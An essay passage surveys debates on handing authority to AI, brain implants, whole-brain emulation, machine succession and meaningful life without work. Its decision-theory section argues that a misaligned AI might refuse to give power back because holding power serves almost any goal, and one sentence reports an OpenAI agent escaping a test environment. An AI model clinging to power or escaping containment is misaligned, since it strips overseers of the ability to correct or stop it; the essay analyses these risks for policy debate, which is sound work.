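Human control has its own problem with consent. Until a public body can set and enforce limits, human control means that company executives such as Altman and Amodei, whom nobody elected, decide when a model is safe enough. A supporter of handover could fairly ask why an aligned AI would be less legitimate than whoever runs the company that built it. This is a good objection to the present arrangement, but it supports giving the decision to elected bodies at least as well as it supports giving it to the AI.

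Even if everyone consented, Teslo's objection about self-determination would remain, because people would still have stopped directing their own civilisation. The usual answer is that most people never directed it anyway. In a country with 100 million voters, one vote almost never changes the result, so an ordinary citizen would hardly notice losing it. Although this is true of each voter, the electorate as a whole can throw out a government, and governments behave differently because they know it.

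People also need to understand roughly what is happening to use such a power. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years no human will understand finance, politics or science. Elections would continue, with no formal handover of power, but voters would be choosing between policies whose effects only machines could follow. Keeping formal authority would not protect people from this, so Harari's worry is more of a problem for Altman and Ball than for Alexander.

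### Whether people could change their minds

Some invented scores make it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that carrying on under human government is worth 60 points, rule by an aligned AI is worth 100, and rule by a misaligned one is worth nothing. If *p* is the chance that the AI is aligned, a permanent handover is worth 100*p*, which beats 60 only when *p* is above 60 per cent. Now suppose people could notice a mistake and take power back, ending up with 50 points because of the damage done. The handover is then better when

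100*p* + 50(1 − *p*) > 60

which is true whenever *p* is above 20 per cent. Being able to reverse the decision cuts the confidence that people need by two-thirds.

This protection is weakest where people would need it most, against a misaligned AI. An AI that governs badly but honestly would give power back when asked, but a misaligned one might refuse, since holding on to power would help it with almost any goal. Central banks are a reassuring precedent only because their officials have no army and a parliament can find other economists. For a handover to be reversible, people would have to keep trained staff, money and control of the police outside the AI's reach, which is expensive to maintain year after year when the system seems to be working.

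The participants often talk past each other because they dispute different numbers. People who worry about alignment think *p* is low. Teslo disputes the 100 points given to the best outcome. If living without self-determination takes more than 40 points off that score, then a permanent handover would not be justified even if the AI were certain to be aligned. The resigned builder she met doubts the 60. If he thinks that people will lose control anyway, and that the result will be worth only 20 points, he should accept a permanent handover at any chance of alignment above 20 per cent, even if he dislikes it.

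### What competition does to every plan

Whether the builder is right depends mostly on competition. Ball concedes that if AI companies that run themselves begin to beat companies run by people, many basic principles of liberalism may have to be abandoned. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks it is easy to oppose a handover in principle. But for decades, organisations have succeeded by handing more of their operations to machines, whatever their original purpose. OpenAI paused training its most capable models in September after one of its agents escaped from a test environment. Altman and Brockman cite the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason the rules have to bind everyone.

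Mowshowitz dislikes the idea of a handover, but as far as he can tell, nearly every alternative is either worse or too unstable to last. He thinks the companies are using pleasant words about democracy in the hope that someone, perhaps the AI, will think of a solution. Jan Leike of Anthropic and Boaz Barak of OpenAI both reject a handover, but Barak's proposal for staying in control requires a cap on the speed of progress that he does not know how to set or enforce. Mowshowitz had already doubted that a sufficiently capable AI could remain a "mere tool" in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, his reply to OpenAI's safety principles. The only alternative he knows of that is less doomed than a handover is not to build superintelligence.

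His criticism of the companies is fair, because a limit that nobody enforces is unstable in the way he describes. But the proposal not to build superintelligence has to meet the same standard, and it requires every capable country to hold back indefinitely from something that would make it richer and stronger. Chalmers's audience at West Point did not believe their own government would hold back. If some authority could enforce a ban, it could presumably enforce OpenAI's limits too, although a ban would be easier to check than limits that change every year.

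In a later post in the same series, Parekh (2026) prefers billions of AIs working for eight billion people to any single ruler. This avoids giving one machine control, but it doesn't by itself solve the problem of competition, because people whose AIs act without asking would still get ahead of people whose AIs wait for an answer.

Competition threatens a careful handover as much as it threatens human control. Alexander wants people to be satisfied that an AI is aligned before they trust it with the world, and that takes time. In a race, a company or an army that feels it can't wait gives authority to whatever AIs are available, whether or not anyone has finished testing them. Alexander, Altman and Mowshowitz therefore first need much the same thing, a way to make every leading developer slow down at once.

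Monitoring AI companies should be easier while only a few can build the most capable models. *AI 2040* would let dozens catch up so that no single company could rule, but that would leave more companies to monitor.

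## Joining machines or being succeeded by them

Supporters and opponents of handing control to machines both treat humans and machines as separate groups. Some people expect that separation to end as humans merge with machines. Others hope that machines will succeed humanity as its descendants. In either case, something called human could remain in charge, but only if the word's meaning changed.

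### What brain implants can do

Kurzweil expects people to keep up with AI by becoming partly AI themselves. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that in the 2030s microscopic robots will connect the outer layer of the brain to computers outside the body. He thinks this will make people millions of times more intelligent by 2045.

The closest thing today to joining a machine is the brain-computer interface, an implant that picks up electrical signals from neurons and sends them to a program, which turns them into cursor movements or words. The people in the trials have paralysis or severe speech problems. In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, a quadriplegic since an accident in 2016, became the first person to receive an implant from Musk's company Neuralink. In *The Merge*, Vance quotes him on how he saw his place in his family: "I just draw in resources." The implant lets him browse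 the web and play chess, and in a testimonial on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page he says it helped him find work.

By January 2026 the company had 21 users, one of whom fed himself with a robot arm, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). In July a participant steered a powered wheelchair by thought, though 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026) points out that the technology still has to be proven in clinical trials.

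Speech implants have had a longer test at home. Casey Harrell has ALS, a muscle-weakening disease that had made it hard for him to speak. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* describes how a team at the University of California, Davis, gave him an implant that turns his attempts to talk into words. Nature Asia reports that over almost two years he used it for more than 3,800 hours and communicated 183,060 sentences, at an average of 56 words a minute. 92 per cent of those sentences were at least mostly correct.

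These are large benefits for people who had lost abilities most people have. But Kurzweil's prediction requires an implant that gives a healthy person a faster connection to a machine than hands and voice already do.

### Implants compared with talking

Engineers measure such a connection in bits per second. One bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so ten bits pick out one item among 1,024. For a patient who moves a cursor to targets on a grid, the usual formula is

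rate = log₂(*N* − 1) × (right selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds

where *N* is the number of squares. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct selection is worth about 9.8 bits.

In 2017, three patients with earlier brain implants at Stanford University reached between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. In October 2026, Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second, which would require about 69 correct selections a minute on a 900-square grid. The company had trained its software on more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings. SecurityLab's *Рекорд мозга* (2026) adds that some users now need ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day.

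Estimates of speech's information rate depend on how much the listener can predict. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) gives only 13 for conversational English, because listeners can guess many words before hearing them. For text, the table uses the mathematician Claude Shannon's old estimate of roughly one bit per character of English, with six characters to a word. The thought-typing entry is the speed of the faster of two patients in Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

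| Way of communicating | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Stanford implants, 2017 | 1.4–3.7 |
| Typing by thought, 22 words a minute | about 2 |
| Harrell's speech implant, 56 words a minute | about 5.6 |
| Typing by hand, 60 words a minute | about 6 |
| Using a mouse by hand | 8–10 |
| Neuralink's record, 2026 | 11.3 |
| Conversation, allowing for context | about 13 |
| Speech, not allowing for context | about 39 |

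The rows are only roughly comparable, because grid targets, unlike words, are unpredictable, and laboratories use different tests. In under ten years, the best implants have gone from much slower than a hand on a mouse to slightly faster, but none is clearly faster than talking. An ordinary home internet connection of 100 million bits per second is almost nine million times as fast as the implant record.

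Better brain-computer interfaces will carry more data. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports over 200 bits per second for the company's own device, but that figure comes from a benchmark of the device and does not show that a person could choose words or actions at that rate.

### The biological part becomes the slow part

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, doubts that a brain implant would let a person keep up with machines. Jiang starts from a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that in typing, movement, memory and other tasks, people make choices that affect the outcome at only about 10 bits per second, though their senses take in roughly a billion. An implant could help if people made decisions much faster than their hands and mouths could express them. But Jiang thinks the decisions themselves probably form slowly, so after some early gains an implant would be idle most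 of the time while its user decided what to do.

Two other neuroscientists, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, object that the limit seems to apply only to deliberate thought, and that the unconscious control of movement carries far more information. If they are right, an implant might one day let a person control a robot body fluently, but it would not help much with governing or research, which depend on deliberate thought.

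Suppose a minister has an implant linked to an AI that drafts 1,024 versions of a budget in one second. At 10 bits per second, the minister could pick one in the next second. But reading a single version would take hours, so the minister would have to guess or accept the AI's recommendation. The implant would speed up the connection to the AI, but the minister would still be like a correspondence chess player who approves the engine's moves.

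Kurzweil can reply that the machine part of the minister would do the reading. He regards the machine as part of the person, so it doesn't matter which part understands the budget. But the person would then soon be almost entirely machine. If the two parts start out equal and the machine part doubles in capacity every year, the biological share falls from half to about 0.1 per cent in ten years. Kurzweil accepts that the non-biological part will come to dominate and still considers the result human.

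Joscha Bach objected that a mind altered enough to compete would keep no relevant trace of humanity. A supporter of enhancement might answer that adults have little in common with the infants they were, and nobody thinks the infants died. This is a fair point about gradual change that people choose for themselves, but it is weaker when people change in order to compete, because they would keep only the traits that did not slow them down. Anyone who kept a slow human habit, such as sleeping on a decision or consulting a spouse, would lose to someone who had removed it.

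Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, imagines people who use superintelligence to become healthier and more beautiful while staying recognisably human. They might live very well, but they could not keep up with the machines.

Enhancement gives people a decisive role only if the altered minds are still the same people. If they are not, that role belongs to successors who remember having been human. Enhancement has already restored roles that patients like Arbaugh and Harrell had reason to value.

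### Copying a whole brain

Whole brain emulation would leave out the biological part. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation because it can imitate the writer without reproducing the processes that generated the writing. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

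The fruit fly is the most complex animal whose adult brain researchers have mapped completely. A 2024 map covers the 139,255 neurons of a female's brain. Januszewski and Jain (2026) present a map of a male's whole central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a software copy of the female brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed its antennae. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the simulated fly cannot form memories because the model has no rules for changing the connections between neurons.

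Lifelike movement is poor evidence of a faithful copy of a brain. Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, used the wiring of a nematode worm to control a simulated fly's body, and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The fly walked very realistically, although a worm's wiring contains nothing about using legs. After the map of the male fly's wiring came out, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined several and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. The creator of the best-known demonstration had trained it on one piece of music, and the demonstration hardly used the fly's visual input.

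Comparing activity inside the model with activity inside the animal gives better evidence. 科学网's *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (2026) describes a model, presented in November, that connects each of a fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that control it. When the researchers prompted the digital fly to turn, a group of its neurons became active in a pattern similar to the one they see in living flies.

Mammals are much further off. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in full detail is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the whole, and contains some 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. The largest human piece is about the same size, less than a millionth of a human brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has dropped from $16,500 in the first worm to about $100 in young zebrafish,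 largely because of AI. At $100 each, reconstructing a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion.

A complete map of a brain's wiring would not be enough to emulate it, because wiring alone does not determine how strongly neurons affect one another, and nobody has recorded over 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Present mapping methods also destroy the brain, since technicians have to fix it chemically and slice it, so a person would have to die before being emulated. Whether the emulation would be that person or a new one with the same memories is a philosophical question.

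### Hanson's emulation economy

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives the most detailed account of a world with human emulations. Hanson calls them ems and works out their lives mostly from standard economics. The first scan is expensive, but each further copy costs only the computer it runs on. If an excellent lawyer agrees to be scanned and each copy costs $3 an hour to run, making copies is profitable while law firms pay $100 an hour, so people keep making them until the fee falls to about $3. Wages in every trade fall to roughly the cost of running an em, as they do in Restrepo's model, but Hanson's workers remember having been human.

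Employers would copy whoever was most productive, so Hanson expects most ems to descend from a few hundred humans. A typical em would run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, so if a human town council took a week to discuss a bridge, it would seem like 19 years to the ems. Hanson thinks the economy might double every month or so, and that the era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it, though to the ems that would be a thousand years or more.

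Ordinary people would retire and live on their investments. The ems, which are copies of human minds, would hold the jobs and make most of the decisions, so the decision-makers would still have human memories and motives. If a copy is the same person as the original, the few hundred people whom employers chose to copy might count as keeping a role, but strangers' copies would have taken over from the other eight billion.

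Hanson assumes that brain emulations, or ems, will arrive before AI that can do most jobs. So far, AI has advanced further than emulation. In November a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, while the best emulation of a fly can't remember anything. If capable AI comes first, ems would have to compete with programs designed for the work, which don't need to reproduce everything a brain does. Ems could then become as uncompetitive as the people they were copied from. AI might also make emulation possible much sooner, but that would not make ems cheaper than AI.

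### Machines as humanity's heirs

Someone who doubts that people can keep up with machines might still welcome being replaced by them. The best-known early statement of this view is *Mind Children* (1988), by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He described intelligent machines as the children of human minds, which would work for people at first and later become independent as humanity faded out. Moravec also imagined a robot surgeon gradually replacing a patient's brain with software while the patient stayed awake, so in his view merging with machines and being succeeded by them could lead to much the same future.

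Daniel Faggella founded Emerj, the company that asked researchers whether humans would matter after the singularity. He turned Moravec's expectation into a goal. He wants AI to produce a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people should want it, rather than themselves, to decide the future. Shapiro interprets him as saying that people have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

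Musk used to fear this outcome. In 2014 he wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." Ginevra Davis explains in *The Silicon Man*, a March 2026 essay in Arena Magazine, that a bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and prepares it for the main system. It then stays on the machine but does nothing more. On 5 October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

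*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Torres also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, which competes with Musk, wrote that Musk was describing a successor species. The post does not call for anyone's death, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that Musk still warns about AI's dangers. In an interview later that month, Musk said that people could not stay in control of a vastly superior intelligence, which would treat them much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) reports that he wants AI to be curious and truthful so that it will find human civilisation worth preserving, a hope for human survival that does not extend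 to people making decisions.

### Whether succession would be good

The case for succession is best made by starting from what makes people valuable. It holds that human lives matter because people can think, feel, love and understand, and none of this obviously depends on being made of carbon. If machines could do all of it, and more deeply, their lives would matter at least as much. People already accept that others will replace them, and many parents are glad when their children surpass them. Davis compares humans, as the bootloader for machine intelligence, to the immigrants who came through Ellis Island, who also prepared the way for others. On this view, insisting that humans must always rule, whatever else comes to exist, is a prejudice in favour of one's own kind.

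Comparing machine successors to children assumes that the machines would be conscious. Parents have excellent reason to think their children are conscious, because children are built as they are. Nobody has comparable evidence about machines, and the walking fly with a worm's wiring is a reason not to rely on behaviour. A machine could talk about its joys without having any, because it learned from people who did. If machines were not conscious, succession would replace eight billion conscious beings with nothing that could enjoy the future, and nobody would be left to notice the mistake. This is a strong reason to wait unless someone finds a reliable test for consciousness.

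Émile Torres, a philosopher and long-standing critic of these ideas, objects that hardly anyone has agreed to be succeeded by machines. Torres writes that about 8.3 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people do not want digital successors to take over, and doubts that hearing more about the promised paradise would change their minds. Nobody has surveyed them, so the figure is rhetorical, but the objection doesn't depend on it, because a few companies could begin a succession that everyone else would have to live with. Older people usually keep their vote while younger generations change the world, which weakens a reply supporters might make, that no generation consents to the world its grandchildren make. Torres also thinks supporters have given little thought to how people would react during the transition, and considers whether it could lead to war, but personally favours only debate and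 persuasion.

Shapiro, who used to believe in succession, thinks the case for it requires showing that humanity is inferior, unworthy and irredeemable, and asks who could judge that. Even if machines were superior, he argues, it would not follow that they should take over the cosmos. He also expects human self-interest to prevent succession, because nobody will invest in humanity's replacement. This point is less convincing, since investors already fund AI that could replace people one task at a time, and Shapiro admits that people might give way to machines gradually.

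The argument from better successors also leaves out what existing people would lose. Few people would think a government should clear a town just because it could resettle it with kinder, cleverer and happier people. The new residents' happiness would not make up for what the old ones lost. The value of machine minds is a reason to create some of them, perhaps a great many, but a further argument is needed to show that humans must make room for them.

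A gentler succession would avoid that objection because nobody would die early. People would have fewer children over several centuries while machines took on more of the world's affairs. Those alive at the time might live comfortably under the machines' rule, but most would have no decisive role, because the last decisive choice would have been to build the successor, and only its builders would have made that choice.

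## Whether life without needed work can be worthwhile

In the gentler kind of succession, machines run the world and people live comfortably in it. People who kept the final say over obedient machines would live much the same way most of the time, because voting occasionally takes few hours. Philosophers have asked whether life could be worth living if everyone were safe and rich and nothing important depended on how hard anyone tried. Social scientists have studied people whose lives partly resemble this.

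### Needing no jobs and needing no effort

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was about how AI could go wrong. In a later book, *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024), he assumes that people have built superintelligence safely and use it well, and asks what they would do then.

Bostrom distinguishes two conditions. In the first, a post-work society, machines do nearly every paid job better and more cheaply than people. People without jobs still need to make an effort to get fit, learn Portuguese or bring up a child. He calls this condition "shallow redundancy", and thinks people could cope with it if their culture prepared them for leisure as well as it now prepares them for work.

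In a "post-instrumental" society, people don't need to put effort into their own projects either, a condition Bostrom calls "deep redundancy". The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, gives two of Bostrom's examples. Tiny robots could condition a person's muscles during sleep, and AI could edit new knowledge and skills directly into the brain. Another reviewer, Chace, adds parenting, which robots might do better than parents. Deep redundancy could be years or millennia away, according to The Independent.

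Getting richer has not brought people much closer to a life without needed work. Almost a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would by now hardly need to work. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom estimated that they work perhaps a quarter less and have spent most of the gain on consumption, some of it meant to outdo other people.

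Bostrom compares everyday necessities, such as paying the rent and brushing one's teeth, to an insect's outer skeleton, because they give a life its shape. Without them, he thinks, people might become "contented pleasure blobs". He thinks even that would be better than it sounds, because pleasure is dismissed too quickly. But people could also take pleasure in things such as beauty or a truth they had understood. They could stay active by setting themselves goals, some of which would come from what other people wanted of them.

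People who could rewrite their own minds could stop themselves from feeling bored, but Chace notes that what they did could still be boring. Bostrom's example is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), who rewires his brain to delight in carving chair legs. Peer is still delighted after carving hundreds of thousands of them, but few readers would want his life, so a life can evidently feel meaningful to the person living it and still seem to lack something.

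The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life is directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. Deep redundancy would make that impossible. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good would not be enough, and offers his own theory on which it can be. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend this theory against its rivals or explain how to weigh extra pleasure against lost meaning. Without that, Bostrom gives readers who share Metz's view no strong reason to change their minds.

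### A world of games

People already set themselves goals that nobody needs them to reach. The philosopher Bernard Suits (2014), in *The Grasshopper*, a dialogue first published in 1978, defined playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golf illustrates the three parts of his longer definition. A golfer wants the ball in the hole, a result that anyone could describe without knowing the game. The rules forbid carrying the ball there, which would be more efficient. The golfer accepts this restriction because it makes playing golf possible.

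Suits thought that if machines did all productive work, people would do nothing but play games. He considered this an ideal existence, since people could live like that only if they had already eliminated want and suffering.

The Irish legal scholar John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that work, which he defines as activity people do for pay, is bad for most people most of the time and that machines should take it over. But he also thinks that automating the rest of life is dangerous, because machines can block human achievement, manipulate people, and turn them into passive recipients of well-being.

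Machines able to take over the dull jobs would probably also take over work that many people would gladly do unpaid, such as scientific discovery and the relief of suffering. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) considers fusing people with machines so that they can keep up. Danaher doubts that this is practical, and if it worked, it might draw people back into the working life he wants them to escape. He prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which people leave scientific discovery and the relief of poverty to machines and spend their time on family, friends and pursuits that resemble games. He considers games trivial in the sense that winning serves no higher purpose, but the skills, friendships and disappointments they produce are still real.

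Danaher's most persuasive argument concerns craft. Nobody needs a blacksmith to make a sword by hand, but making one well takes years of devotion. A smith who doesn't have to sell swords has no commercial pressure to cut corners and can think only about the sword. Chess and Go players have shown that people can stay devoted to a skill after machines surpass them at it. But Danaher may underrate what customers contribute. They tell a carpenter when a table wobbles, and part of the pleasure of making a good table is knowing that someone will use it.

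It is also hard to know what the games would be like. Suits urged people to start devising the games of utopia now, but never described them. The philosopher Yorke objects that without a description the ideal is unintelligible (discussed in Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018). That seems too harsh, since nobody in 1900 could have described a video game, but it is a fair reason not to assume that there will be enough good games to fill a life.

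In his Astral Codex Ten review of *Deep Utopia*, Scott Alexander doubts that even familiar sports would survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict from people's genes exactly how much they would lift after two years of perfect training, the winner would be whichever of the most gifted lifters skipped the fewest sessions. Team sports would be harder to predict, but in a world of engineered bodies, organisers would struggle to decide what counted as an unfair advantage.

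In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, the essayist Jack Despain Zhou (2026) describes a friend who asked Claude to improve the tool-assisted speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, an attempt to finish the video game as fast as possible with software help. The friend had never speedrun the game, but had a new world record after a couple of days of prompting. Players could ban AI, as chess organisers do, but the contest would then depend on everyone agreeing to ignore the easy way, as golf does.

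### Whether a chosen obstacle can replace a need

People who want others to need them will find little comfort in challenges they set themselves. Someone who climbs a mountain for fun can turn back when it rains, but a doctor on the way to a patient has to keep going. Bostrom accepts that self-made goals are "fake purposes in some sense".

Making an activity dangerous does not solve the problem, because the danger does not make anyone need the activity. Bostrom briefly suggests zones without rescue technology, where a climber on Everest could die. Alexander likes this idea more than anything else in the book, but asks what should happen to a climber who falls into a crevasse, regrets the choice and calls for help.

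Bostrom's better reply is that people sometimes need a particular person to do something. In the Clearer Thinking interview, the host, Spencer Greenberg, gives the example of a wedding speech. An AI might write a wittier speech than a friend would, but the couple would be disappointed to learn that their friend had put no thought into it. They wanted the speech to come from the friend, so having an AI write it would not meet that need.

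Traditions can work the same way. If robots performed a family's rituals, the family would not be keeping up its tradition. Alexander mentions a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, and nobody else can do that for them. Promises and apologies are even clearer cases. If a woman promises her dying brother that she will visit his grave every spring, sending a machine in her place would break the promise, however advanced the machine, because she promised to go herself.

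This reply is less convincing when people invent needs to keep one another busy. In the Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander imagines one person vowing to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has someone to save. He finds this gimmicky. But the couple who invited their friend to speak were not trying to give the friend something to do. A need seems real if people would have it even without wanting to keep someone busy.

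There may be too few such needs to give everyone a lasting purpose. Writing a wedding speech takes a few evenings, and Chace reports that even parenting could not give purpose to all of a very long life. People might also stop needing their friends. Greenberg said that a friend still preferred telling her problems to him rather than to an AI, but that she did not feel this way about all her friends, and he wondered what she would prefer in a year. The experiments in which people wanted emotional support from a human give some reason to think this need will last.

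Bostrom hopes that less urgent reasons for acting, such as honouring ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape, would matter more once the urgent ones were gone. Almost the opposite happened in an Austrian village where most people suddenly lost their work.

### People who have lost their work or could stop

Marienthal, a village about twenty miles from Vienna, grew up around a textile factory that closed in 1929. Two years later, three-quarters of its families were living on unemployment payments. A team of psychologists began studying the village that winter and spent about 120 working days there. Lazarsfeld (1932) explains in *An unemployed village* that they came as helpers, handing out clothes and running a sewing class, to gain people's trust. They also collected household budgets, library records and hour-by-hour accounts of people's days.

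In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel report that people had far more free time but did less with it. Library loans fell by 49 per cent between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging. The village park, once a source of pride, became overgrown. The researchers hid at a window and counted how often people stopped as they walked along the main street. Of 68 men, 39 stopped at least three times, compared with 3 of 32 women. One man, accounting for his morning, could only write, "In the meantime midday comes around."

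The women of Marienthal kept a better sense of time than the men because they were "merely unpaid, not really unemployed". Their households needed them all day. Yet many longed to return to the factory, and not only for the wages. One said that "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive". Being needed at home gave their days order but did not replace the company they had lost. The philosopher Jean-Philippe Deranty, interviewed in Farsight's *Why We Shouldn’t Wish Work Away*, similarly defends work as something that binds communities together. Danaher replies that work also keeps people from their families and friends. He is right, but the women's experience suggests that free time alone does not bring people together.

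Jahoda and colleagues classed 23 per cent of the families as unbroken, 70 per cent as resigned and 7 per cent as broken. The unbroken families had more money, an average of 34 schillings a month against 23 for the broken, by Lazarsfeld's figures. Typical incomes had fallen to a quarter of normal wages, and one boy missed eight days of school because he had no shoes. Sixty people, probably among the most energetic, had already emigrated. Some villagers recovered a little, and the theatre club went from four productions in 1929 to ten in 1930. The study therefore shows the combined effect of unemployment and poverty, mostly on people who could not leave, and cannot isolate the effect of having nothing to do.

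In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the difference had not faded after more than a decade. But winners can choose whether to work, and they mostly keep working. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) found in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* that each 100 kronor of prize money lowered a winner's yearly earnings by only about 1 krona.

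Danaher wrote in 2019 that people in basic income experiments "do not succumb to idleness". A large American trial has since partly supported that claim. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compares 1,000 people on low incomes, randomly chosen to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with 2,000 who received $50 a month. The larger payments reduced work by an hour or two a week, and recipients spent more of that time on leisure than on any other activity. They knew the money would stop, so they had good reason to keep their jobs.

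Retirement is a closer comparison to life without needed work, because most retired people do not expect to work again. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) used annual survey data on the same people in Germany. Unemployed people became substantially more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they had no job before or after. The life satisfaction of people who retired from a job hardly changed on average. Much of the unhappiness of unemployment may therefore come from believing that one ought to be working.

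All these people lived in a world where others still had to work, so the studies could make life without needed work look either worse or better than it would be. If nobody had a job, nobody would need to feel ashamed of being without one, and the German result suggests that this would be a great relief. But a retired woman who looks after her grandchildren is useful because her daughter has to be at work, and a lottery winner who gets tired of leisure can find a job. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* offers aristocrats, monks, athletes and pensioners as models of life without work, but aristocrats could spend the evening reading novels because other people did the household work. Even in Marienthal, where nearly everyone had lost the same job, people had hoped that a new owner would restart the looms.

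### What usefulness leaves out

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) rejects the assumption behind the worry about redundancy, that people matter because of what they can do better than machines. At a conference in 2023, she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a machine without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could be "superhuman" merely because it solved problems faster. She thinks the word hides what people value about being human and encourages them to think less of their own power to choose.

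Vallor also wrote that the most ordinary human does vastly more than the most powerful AI system. That became harder to believe after a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, but her point about value still holds. A father's love for his daughter is not worth less because a machine is better at mathematics, and it would not be worth less if machines turned out to be conscious too. This is a reason to think that people's lives would still matter after deep redundancy, but it does not give them anything to do or any say in how the world is run.

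Stuart Russell fears that people who leave everything to machines will forget how to maintain their own civilisation, which he calls enfeeblement. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, November 2026) argues that the capacity most at risk is care, the ability to find that some people and projects matter more than others. Rousse divides care into four skills that need practice: being open to what matters, putting it into words, committing to it without guarantees, and making and keeping promises with other people. Someone who lets an AI write a wedding speech misses a chance to practise putting what matters into words, and someone who lets it handle every arrangement with friends gets less practice at making and keeping promises.

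Care is never finished, because whatever a person cares about can always do better or worse. Rousse contrasts care with a solved problem, which suggests that Bostrom's "solved world" could never be completely solved for people who still cared about one another. It also means that the needs Bostrom relies on, such as promises and traditions, would last only while people could still care about them.

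Nobody has measured this kind of enfeeblement. The neglected park in Marienthal resembles it, but the villagers were poor and had no AI. Some people have regretted sending personal messages that Claude wrote, which fits Rousse's account a little better. Rousse wants designers to build AI that helps people find their own words, though many users may prefer AI that writes for them. Care also does not make a life good by itself, since drug cartels, as Rousse points out, care about their business.

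Zhou objects to the comfortable future itself. When he read Alexander's suggestion that people could ask a godlike AI to arrange the world, his reaction was "I don't want this." He thinks even one person is a coalition of competing wills, so no single power could be trusted to arrange life for everyone. He also thinks a permanent settlement would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it.

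Zhou wants to keep his own way of writing. He spent years developing it, and Claude Fable 5.2 can now often recognise his unpublished essays as his. He is uneasy about losing his anonymity but proud that his style is so distinctive. Danaher could count this as craft, since a machine's skill at writing doesn't undo what Zhou achieved. They disagree about whether people should withdraw from everything else. Danaher suggests that if machines relieve suffering better than people do, people may have a duty to leave that work to them. Zhou would refuse any future in which people became irrelevant, even one with more pleasure or better games, because he wants people to shape their own future.

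Alexander's review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* suggests that politics, which the book hardly mentions, might remain a source of purpose after every material problem had been solved. Somebody would still have to decide, for example, whether climbers may enter a zone where nobody will rescue them. Machines could predict how many would die, but the people who wanted to climb, and those who would miss them, would still have reason to settle the rule themselves.
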